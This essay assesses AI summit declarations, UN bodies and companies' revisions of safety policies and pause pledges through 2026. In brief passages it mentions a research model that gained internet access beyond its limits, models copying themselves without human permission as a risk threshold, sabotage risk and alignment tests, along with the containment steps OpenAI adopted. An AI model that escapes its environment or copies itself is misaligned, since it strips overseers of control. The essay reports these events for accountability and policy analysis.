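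In the group's manual, the Global Governance Program warns against assuming that a G7 summit fully caused what followed unless someone has traced in detail how the government reached its decision, because a G7 promise may repeat one from another international body or from a national leader's speech. It also warns that precise promises with short timetables may lead governments to satisfy the wording instead of dealing with the underlying problem. For example, an AI ministry that promised 50 safety tests by December could meet the target by choosing easy ones.

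That is a reason to choose the number carefully, but it does not make a promise to "promote AI safety" any better. If AI companies replaced their White House commitments with the clearer ones that Wang and colleagues wanted, their scores might well fall in the first year, even if the companies did more safety work.

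## What followed the AI summits' declarations

The Toronto groups grade the G7 and G20 but not the AI summits, where many other states have made promises since 2023. The summit texts are short enough to check promise by promise. In much of each text, states only "welcome", "recognise" or "note" things, which would not count as promises under the Toronto rules.

The table lists the main promises of future action and keeps the states' own verbs. The promises come from *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the Seoul texts reproduced by Australia's Department of Industry, the UN's Global Digital Compact (a 2024 agreement on digital technology), the Paris statement on the Prime Minister of Canada's website (2025), and the New Delhi text from India's Ministry of External Affairs.

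| Text | Promise | Date set | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "look forward to meeting again" | 2024 | Kept, in Seoul in May 2024 |
| Bletchley | "resolve to support" an international network of research on frontier AI safety | None | Kept, on a generous reading, through a scientific report and a network of institutes |
| Bletchley | "resolve to sustain" an inclusive global dialogue | None | Kept so far, with a summit every year |
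| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | "shared ambition to develop" an international network on AI safety science | None | Kept in November 2024; members later renamed the network |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | "resolve to work together to advance" reports on AI risk | First full report expected before the Paris summit | Kept |
| Seoul ministers | "plan to collaborate" on identifying thresholds for severe risk | Proposals before the Paris summit | Lapsed |
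| UN Compact, September 2024 | "commit to" establish a scientific panel and initiate a global dialogue on AI governance | None | Kept in 2026 |
| Paris, February 2025 | "will keep addressing" AI's risks to information integrity | None | Too vague to judge |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | "will work to foster" shared understanding of how AI could serve humanity | None | Too vague to judge |

States kept most of the promises that outsiders can check. But these were mainly promises to meet, support reports and set up forums, which are easy for governments to keep and do not restrict what their companies build. The promise on thresholds, which was the most likely to lead to restrictions, lapsed.

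### Two promises with the same deadline

At Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU looked ahead to two pieces of work before the Paris summit of February 2025: the full version of an interim scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, and proposals on the thresholds at which a model would pose severe risks without adequate safeguards. The ministers' examples included a model that could help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons, and one that could copy itself without human permission.

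The report came out in January 2025 as the *International AI Safety Report*, and a second edition followed a year later. According to the report's Office of the Chair (*2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026), more than 100 experts worked on the second edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel.

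The Paris statement does not mention thresholds. It commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "notes" the voluntary commitments launched there. In its recommendations for Paris, the think tank CFG was still asking governments to take "first steps" towards common thresholds. A year later, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called the world's risk management frameworks "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks". The declaration from the summit he was about to host does not mention thresholds either.

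The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, had raised expectations higher than the text justified. It described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", but the ministers had signed a plan to collaborate, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration". Officials could have satisfied that wording by exchanging a draft in private. However, neither of the next two summit texts explains what became of the plan, so it counts as lapsed.

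The same governments put both tasks in the same document with the same target date, so the deadline doesn't explain why only the report was delivered. One difference is that specific people and institutions were responsible for the report. The UK had commissioned it, a UK government institute ran its secretariat, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it. Nobody in particular was responsible for the thresholds, which ministers meant to work out with companies, academics and civil society. This fits the prediction that promises are more likely to be kept when they assign the work to someone.

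Agreeing on thresholds was also a bigger commitment than welcoming a report, which requires no change from a government. A government that agrees on a threshold may later have to stop one of its own companies from crossing it. Two promises are too few to show which difference mattered more. It is also unclear how much the declarations contributed to the report, since the UK might have paid for it anyway. They may have done more to bring in other countries than to get the report produced.

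The summits' priorities were also changing. Four months before the Paris summit, Csernatoni warned in *The AI Governance Arms Race* (2024) that France was playing down safety in favour of economic growth. The Paris statement lists wider access to AI as its first priority, and its second includes "safe" as one of seven adjectives.

### The safety institutes change their names

Leaders at Seoul hoped to create a network of government institutes that test advanced models and study their risks. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. The network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

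Testing continued under the new names. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

CAISI's role within the US government is less certain. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. It put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gave CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the scheme would connect to CAISI's evaluations.

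Leaders at the Seoul summit promised a network of AI safety institutes, and they kept that promise when the network first met. But they had not set its membership, budget or programme, so governments could change its emphasis without going against anything they had signed.

### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN carried out its promises in less than two years. An earlier UN advisory body had recommended a scientific panel on AI, as Secretary-General António Guterres recalled in the UN's *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. States promised to create the panel in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, and the General Assembly created both the panel and the global dialogue on AI governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Their first comprehensive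 assessment is due in 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*.

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN members could take part, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026). The United States took part at working level, and a White House science adviser delivered its remarks.

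The Global Dialogue on AI Governance easily did what states had promised, because its purpose was "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned", as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* (2026). There was less agreement on substance. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), the statement from the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law. Universal access to the technology was the only recurring theme that seemed likely to produce commitments.

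The consultations before the meeting help explain why access has overtaken safety in these texts. Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues reported that only governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

Both bodies are temporary for now. The panel has a three-year remit, and the General Assembly has authorised only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027. *The Internet Had a North Star* (Komaitis, 2026) quotes Elonnai Hickok of the Global Network Initiative as saying that the summits and the dialogue had "produced few sustained mechanisms for collective action". Her organisation has an interest in this criticism because it is promoting its own project to fill the gap, but the short mandates support her claim.

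### Who signed, and what they signed

The United States, the United Kingdom and China have not always signed the same texts:

| State | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| United Kingdom | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| China | Signed | Took part but did not sign | Signed | Signed |

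The US and UK seem to have had different reasons for refusing to sign the Paris declaration. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that the US vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". The UK objected that the text offered too little. Downing Street said it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided "harder questions" about national safety, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025). Downing Street denied that it was following the US.

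The New Delhi Declaration, issued a year later, was not the more substantial text Britain may have wanted. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times in fewer than a thousand words, and all three countries signed it. Daily Sabah counted 88 endorsements when the declaration came out, and a few more followed.

Support for declarations on military AI fell between 2023 and 2026. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). According to Reuters, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general "call to action" at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. In February 2026, at A Coruña in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles, including human responsibility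 for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China did not sign.

The New Delhi summit took place two weeks later, so the same governments were deciding what to sign at almost the same time, and many more of them signed the less demanding text. This fits the depth argument, but military secrecy matters more for weapons than for skills training, and strained relations between the United States and Europe may also have discouraged some countries from signing. For both summit series, the number of signatures is a poor measure of how much states have promised.

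### Steps towards law, or a substitute for it

The philosopher Luciano Floridi thinks declarations like these can do harm. His *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* distinguishes between "iterative" soft law, which gradually moves towards binding rules, and "substitutive" soft law, which is used instead of them. His example of the iterative kind is European data protection, where decades of non-binding frameworks shaped the EU's binding regulation, the GDPR. With the substitutive kind, governments keep announcing principles but never build a way to enforce them.

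Floridi compares the result to monetary inflation, because each declaration that leads to no enforcement makes the next one less likely to change anyone's behaviour. Companies and officials who follow the subject learn to ignore the announcements, while the wider public assumes somebody is in charge. Governments can then answer calls for a law by pointing to the work already under way. Tingley and Tomz's climate survey gives this last worry some support, since a small pledge made respondents less willing to back a large cut in emissions.

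He offers four signs that drafters can check while they are still negotiating:

1. The text has a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date, or some mechanism for review.
2. It presents itself as preparation for a binding instrument, with a specific timeline.
3. It gives specific responsibilities to identifiable actors.
4. It creates a duty to monitor or report, however small.

Floridi considers a text with none of these signs almost certainly substitutive. A text with all four may still come to nothing if governments lose interest. He judges the UNESCO, Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi texts to be predominantly substitutive, and only the OECD principles arguably iterative. The table applies his signs to two of them:

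| Sign | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause or review | None, though states expected to meet again in 2024 | None, though ministers set a date for threshold proposals |
| Preparation for a binding instrument, with a timeline | None | None |
| Identifiable actors with specific tasks | None | Weak: safety institutes "or other relevant institutions" would share methods |
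| Duty to monitor or report | None; states only encouraged transparency | None |

His verdict has held up so far on binding rules, as neither text had led to a binding international agreement by December 2026. States did negotiate a binding treaty on AI and human rights, but they did so through the Council of Europe, which is separate from the summits. A complete test would also have to cover national laws that drew on ideas from the summits.

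The signs are less useful for predicting what else a declaration will produce. Floridi's method produces a single result for the whole Seoul statement, even though the report that ministers expected appeared and the thresholds did not. Applying his third sign to each promise separately would have distinguished them, because only the report had identifiable people working on it.

Floridi's scoring is also open to dispute. He finds no monitoring mechanism in UNESCO's Recommendation, although it has a chapter on monitoring and evaluation. He acknowledges that nuclear governance was also slow to develop. The first nuclear explosions were in 1945, but the International Atomic Energy Agency dates from 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1968. He argues that AI is different because it changes within months, and that the states and companies best placed to bring order have the least reason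 to do so. He may be right, but after only three years it is hard to tell whether the declarations are a slow start toward binding rules or a permanent substitute for them.

### The OECD principles as a test

Defenders of declarations reply that governments need shared evidence and working institutions before they can agree on law. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN, makes a version of this case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). He argues that climate change and biodiversity show how scientific assessment can spur collective action, provided it keeps its credibility with scientists and its legitimacy with governments. The UN panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they feared politicising its evidence, but they acknowledge in their report that by the time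 the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

The OECD principles are the best available test of the reply, because they date from 2019 and even Floridi counts them as a partial success. They have been revised and a committee reports on progress, so they show three of his four signs, but they have no timeline for a binding instrument. Yet Floridi says the legislative history of the EU's AI Act refers to them explicitly. He calls all four signs necessary, but by his own account soft law can feed into binding rules without such a timeline.

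The OECD principles had two advantages that the summit declarations lack. The OECD already had a system in which governments review one another's policies, and the EU could turn ideas into law. The legislative history of the EU AI Act refers to the OECD, but the Act may have been the same without it. The EU also drew on principles from its own expert group, which included Floridi.

The UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* both have people whose job is to keep the work going, which was one of the things that helped the OECD principles. But neither is backed by a legislature, so their findings will become binding only if national governments or the EU choose to act on them.

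## How companies rewrote their safety policies

A company can rewrite its safety policy without anyone else's agreement, so these policies can change often. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Comparing versions shows when a company stopped promising something. Scorecards can miss this if they only check whether a company keeps its current promises.

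### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was the first safety framework from any AI company. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each higher level required stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" if its models improved faster than its protections, which meant it would stop making more capable models or delay releasing them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

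Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. Even then, Anthropic said it would consult governments before loosening its rules.

| Version | Date | Loosened or removed | Added or tightened |
|---|---|---|---|
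| 1.0 | September 2023 | | Pledge to pause; rivals' models are no excuse |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests at least every six months instead of three; Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival lacks them | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
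| 2.2 | May 2025 | Protection of models against theft by sophisticated insiders | |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Unilateral pledge to pause; future security against theft by states | Regular risk reports, public safety goals, outside review in some cases |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Full risk reports for all staff with regular clearance, now for at least 200 employees | Statement that Anthropic may pause even when not required; a say for its oversight trust in outside reviews |

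The second version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, reversed the 2023 footnote. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, traces how the emergency exception grew in that version into the broader clause on rivals' safeguards. Anthropic's changelog for the version lists 11 "notable changes" but leaves this one out.

The pledge remained in place until 2026. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still committed to "pause training until" its security was good enough for the model it was building. It also committed to withdrawing a finished model from use or deleting it if no temporary measure could make it safe enough.

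Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry list includes security strong enough to stop most theft by states, which the old policy had required of Anthropic at higher danger levels. Anthropic now writes of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

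It still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could double the pace of AI progress:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

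Neither situation applies if Anthropic is in a close race with a careless rival, the case that worries most people. Anthropic also admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. The new promise is therefore much like the conditional pledges in the pause game, which hold only when each side can see what the other is doing.

Anthropic replaced the old pledge with a promise of a public risk report every three to six months and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals that it calls "not hard commitments". It must get an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. It also promised to keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as they already were, whatever its rivals do.

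### How much notice the public had

In version 2.2 of its safety policy, Anthropic promised to publish any new version "before any changes take effect". It released version 3.0 on the day that version took effect. Anthropic may have met the old wording by a few hours, but outsiders had no time to object. The new wording allows publication "prior to or on its effective date", so same-day changes now clearly comply.

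Anthropic had also promised to record any differences in a changelog. The entry for version 3.0, the largest rewrite so far, is two sentences long and refers readers to an online announcement. The announcement explains the end of the unilateral approach, but Williams and Freund found that the new policy stops covering radiological and nuclear weapons without explanation.

The debate inside Anthropic had lasted a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says he began pushing for the change in February 2025 and later led the rewrite. He also mentions private feedback on previews of the text, so the people Anthropic chose to consult had the longest notice.

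### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic mainly blamed competition. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy similarly argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic added that this situation had "not yet arisen", so it was removing the pledge in anticipation of a problem.

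In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- The company could not tell whether its models had crossed the danger thresholds. They passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either.
- Governments had become more interested in economic competition than in AI safety.
- Some of the protections were probably beyond any one company. The research organisation RAND had found that the highest level of security for a model was "currently not possible".

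Anthropic wrote that it could have made compliance easy by defining its higher safety levels loosely, but that this would have undermined the point of the policy. This is a fair argument for changing the text openly, but a weaker one for removing the pledge, because a company that can't build the required protections can still stop.

Karnofsky answers that stopping alone would do more harm than good. He thinks rivals would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that the public would see Anthropic as alarmist because the evidence of danger was still ambiguous. He also argues that the pledge distorted the company's judgement. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to have the protections ready without a pause that might last years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant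 capabilities", though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements.

This is unusually candid evidence from an insider, and it applies to every pledge of this kind. A company that tests its own models and faces the consequences of the results has a reason to find them safe. It can deal with that pressure by removing the consequences, but it can also let someone else decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has moved only part of the way towards letting others decide.

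Karnofsky is less convincing about what the company had promised. He writes that "we've always had language in there" warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is true of the policy from October 2024 onward, but the 2023 version had only the narrow emergency exception and a footnote that suggested the opposite. He also describes the unilateral commitment as "implied". Yet Anthropic said in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government, that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally", and it called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

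Readers had good reason to take this literally. One critic, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled that Anthropic employees had, in almost every conversation on the subject, called the policy an explicit commitment and said the company should be held to it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

Williams and Freund were mostly negative about the rewrite at first but later became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since doing so no longer breaks a prominent promise. They argue that if the problem is competition, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds everyone. They also suggest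 promises Anthropic could have kept regardless of what its competitors did, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before releasing its most capable models.

### Did four companies weaken their pledges?

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. Axios noted that several of the institute's reviewers share its concerns about advanced AI. The companies' own statements support the finding more strongly for some companies than for others.

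| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording | Does the finding hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause whenever protections fall behind (2023) | Delay only with a clear lead, or if all close rivals are safe (2026) | Yes |
| OpenAI | No release above "medium" risk and no further development above "high" (2023) | Both allowed with sufficient safeguards, which OpenAI may adjust if a rival lacks them (2025) | Yes, though a duty to halt remained |
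| Google DeepMind | Put work on hold or take other precautions (2024) | Adoption of the measures may depend on other developers (2025) | Yes, but the first pledge was already weak |
| Meta | Stop if a model could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta cannot reduce the risk (2025) | A fuller framework (by 2026) | Not on this wording alone |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* began as a December 2023 draft that scored models from low to critical on several kinds of risk, after taking account of safeguards. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or below, and continue developing only those that scored high or below. The April 2025 version replaced these limits with a judgement about whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Outsiders can check a fixed limit more easily than a judgement about what is sufficient, though a company can defend the change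 as more sensible because a dangerous ability matters less if nobody can misuse it.

The 2025 version also said that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make the clause narrower than a general permission to match competitors. The announcement condition is particularly useful because OpenAI would break its own commitment if it adjusted the requirements without telling the public.

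Under Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, if a model reached a warning threshold before protections were ready, the company would put development or release on hold, or introduce other measures such as more precise tests. This was not a firm promise to pause, and the 2025 clause on other developers weakened it further. The institute advises Google DeepMind to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments".

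The finding is hardest to confirm for Meta. Meta's first framework already limited when it would stop, so those limits show that the pledge was conditional but not that Meta weakened it. The institute's summary does not identify the words that Meta changed. The institute's main recommendations to Meta don't mention pausing, but neither do its recommendations to OpenAI, whose texts do show a retreat.

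### Learning, renegotiation and retreat

Karnofsky complains that people treat any loosening of a safety policy as dishonourable. He has a point, because a company that can never correct a bad rule will either follow it pointlessly or avoid making rules. But companies can describe almost any change as a lesson learned, so each such claim needs to be checked.

A policy change counts as **learning** if the company can name something it found out after it wrote the old rule, and if a person who cared only about reducing risk would prefer the new rule.

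In an **open renegotiation**, the company admits that the new rule requires less of it, publishes the change before the old rule would have applied, and gives people who relied on the promise a chance to object or something worthwhile in return.

A policy change is a **retreat** if the new rule requires less of the company at a point it has reached or expects to reach soon, and nothing of similar force replaces the old rule.

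A change can meet more than one of these criteria. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed on its policy page that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the interval to six months because, the company said, frequent testing was taking time from better testing. The extension looks like a retreat because it came just after a missed deadline, but learning is the more plausible description because the delay was short and the company reported it voluntarily.

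Two changes in spring 2025 look worse. Anthropic said when it announced its original policy that it would write the protections for safety level 4 before it reached level 3. In March 2025 it dropped a related rule from the policy that required it to define the tests for each level in advance. It added thresholds that it expected would need level 4 protections, but left the protections themselves for a future update. In May it activated level 3 for the first time, and in February 2026 it still described the higher levels as "largely undefined".

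Also in May 2025, Anthropic decided that level 3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It explained in its changelog that the main danger came from large numbers of people misusing a model, and that few employees were in a position to steal one. Karnofsky later added that protecting against such employees would have been "an unrealistic goal for the amount of time we ended up having". Both explanations can be true, but the second implies that Anthropic changed the standard because it could not meet it. A critic's post in May was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. "Quietly" is only partly fair, because Anthropic had listed the change.

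Anthropic was much more open about removing its pledge to pause than about adding the 2024 clause. It admitted that it was promising less, published its reasons, and offered risk reports in return. This was closer to a renegotiation, but nobody outside the company could refuse the new terms. The change was still a retreat, because a report on a dangerous model is a poor substitute for a promise not to build it, and Anthropic expected to need the pledge soon.

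Anthropic's old policy required the company to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned AI to acceptable levels if a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its latest model had not reached this threshold, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had already published a report on the danger of sabotage by that model, so it had done much of the work that the old threshold would have required.

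Anthropic has since changed the new threshold too. According to the July 2026 changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model does not cross the threshold if AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays constant because other sources of progress are slowing down. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A reasonable argument for the change is that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But the change also means a model could contribute enormously to AI research without triggering the strictest rules.

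Google's removal of its weapons pledge in February 2025 is a simpler case, and by these tests it was a retreat. Google cited competition, which is a reason to want military work but not evidence that the 2018 limits were mistaken. It published its new principles before signing its classified contract with the Pentagon, so it did not secretly violate its own policy. But it gave the employees and customers who had relied on the pledge nothing comparable in return.

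The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, like Google, relaxed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept some limits, and gave up a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its models. A narrow promise that a company keeps even when it loses business may restrain it more than a broad one it later drops.

### OpenAI's rules and what it did in 2026

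In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in its framework, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The rating means the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own.

OpenAI also paused work twice and held back a model. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell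 short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

The table compares these decisions with the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*. That is the natural standard, but the headline of Axios' August report suggests OpenAI was already changing its rules.

| Decision | What the April 2025 text required | Did OpenAI follow it? |
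|---|---|---|
| Developing and releasing GPT-6 Astra at "critical" | Halt development until OpenAI has set a standard for critical-level safeguards, then meet it during development and before release | Only if it had set and met that standard in time |
| August pause of some training | A halt at "critical" without such a standard | Not enough if the model was already critical and no standard existed; otherwise voluntary |
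| September pause of training and evaluation | No specific duty to pause after a model gains internet access | It apparently did more than the text required |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Sufficient safeguards against the listed risks before release | Yes, and failing alignment tests was apparently a further reason to wait |

The change in the first row matters most. Under the 2023 draft, OpenAI could not have released or kept developing a model that still scored critical after safeguards. Under the 2025 text, it could do both if its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's release of a model it rated critical therefore doesn't show whether it kept its promise. To determine that, outsiders would need the date on which OpenAI first judged the model critical, the safeguard standard in force on that date, and evidence of whether the model met it.

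OpenAI could not use its clause about rivals without announcing it publicly. Its leaders could also overrule its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such decisions, and the Future of Life Institute urged the company to remove that power.

OpenAI's two pauses seem to have had little to do with the thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI had written rules for pausing over some risks, but the Midas Project, the watchdog that also graded the Seoul promises, told Fortune that the framework has no assessment for loss of control over AI. Loss of control was the danger when a research model got onto the internet.

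OpenAI has since written stricter rules. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company now runs its most advanced training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These changes meet the test for learning because they followed a specific failure and make the company's task harder.

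### Pauses that no pledge required

Anthropic also paused some of its work, nine months after deleting its promise to pause. On 30 November 2026, Amodei listed the company's "voluntary actions" in the sequel to his essay on slowing down. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, to January. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models.

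A reader who had only compared versions of the policy would probably have predicted that Anthropic would not delay training. The pause was limited, since Anthropic had updated its top models earlier that month, and Amodei said the delay was a precaution and not a response to a specific danger. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* called the company's idea of good practice "still woefully inadequate". But the delays were costly, and the policy did not clearly require them.

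The old text also doesn't show that Anthropic would have paused if it had kept the pledge. Anthropic says it had stronger protections ready when it needed them in May 2025, so the pledge never forced it to stop. Karnofsky does not believe that any leading AI company would stop for long because of a policy like this. If he is right, the pledge would have failed anyway, and deleting it mattered less than the change in wording suggests.

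The old policy may still have had other effects. Karnofsky believes that without something very like it, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. That took work by many teams with other priorities, and a public goal gave them a shared reason to do it. His view of what would have happened without the policy is only one insider's judgement, but comparing versions of the policy could not have revealed this effect. The spring 2025 versions show that Anthropic was loosening its rules in the same months when, by his account, they were making its models safer.

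The new public goals are also producing some results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months before the target date. Goals like this are easier to meet than a pledge to pause, partly because Anthropic chose them to be achievable.

Anthropic plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The framework may bring back some of what the company removed from its safety policy, but it would restore something like the 2023 pledge only if it required Anthropic to slow down even when a careless rival does not.

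## Company promises with a checkable deliverable

Anthropic's framework on the pace of AI development is due on 15 January 2027, so anyone will be able to check then whether it has appeared. Since 2023, AI companies have made other promises that outsiders could check, such as publishing a document or having a government test a model before its release. Their outcomes often depended on a word that nobody had defined.

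| Promise | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of its computing power for controlling superintelligent AI | July 2023 | No schedule; July 2027 at the latest | Lapsed by May 2024 |
| Several companies: government testing of models before release | November 2023 | None | No written promise to judge |
| Google: public safety reports on major models | 2023 and 2024 | None | Reinterpreted |
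| 27 companies: steps against deceptive AI in elections | From February 2024 | None for reporting | Partly kept by many; lapsed for those that reported nothing |
| xAI: an updated safety framework | February 2025 | May 2025 | Partly kept, about three months late |
| Amazon: a safety framework | May 2024 | February 2025 | Kept |

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than humans. Such research needs a lot of computing power, or compute, which product teams also want. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of its promise of compute. In the first, the company was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". In the second, it was dedicating that share "over the next four years" to the whole problem and expected many teams to contribute.

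OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. Six people familiar with its work told Fortune that the team had never received anything close to the promised computing power (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The team got a much smaller share through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets.

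Outsiders could not have seen this, because companies don't disclose how they divide their chips. They learned of it after Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing their shares in the company under exit agreements that banned criticism. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Its chief executive and president publicly answered Leike by describing a safety approach based more on testing models in development than on theories about future ones.

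The promise left open which total OpenAI would take the share from and when the team would receive it. One source said the team never learned whether it would get 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year until a large final instalment. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, the team should have had about 17 units by the time it closed under the first schedule, 4 under the second and perhaps only 1 under the third. Readers could also mistake the total. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and reported a fifth of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could be far more.

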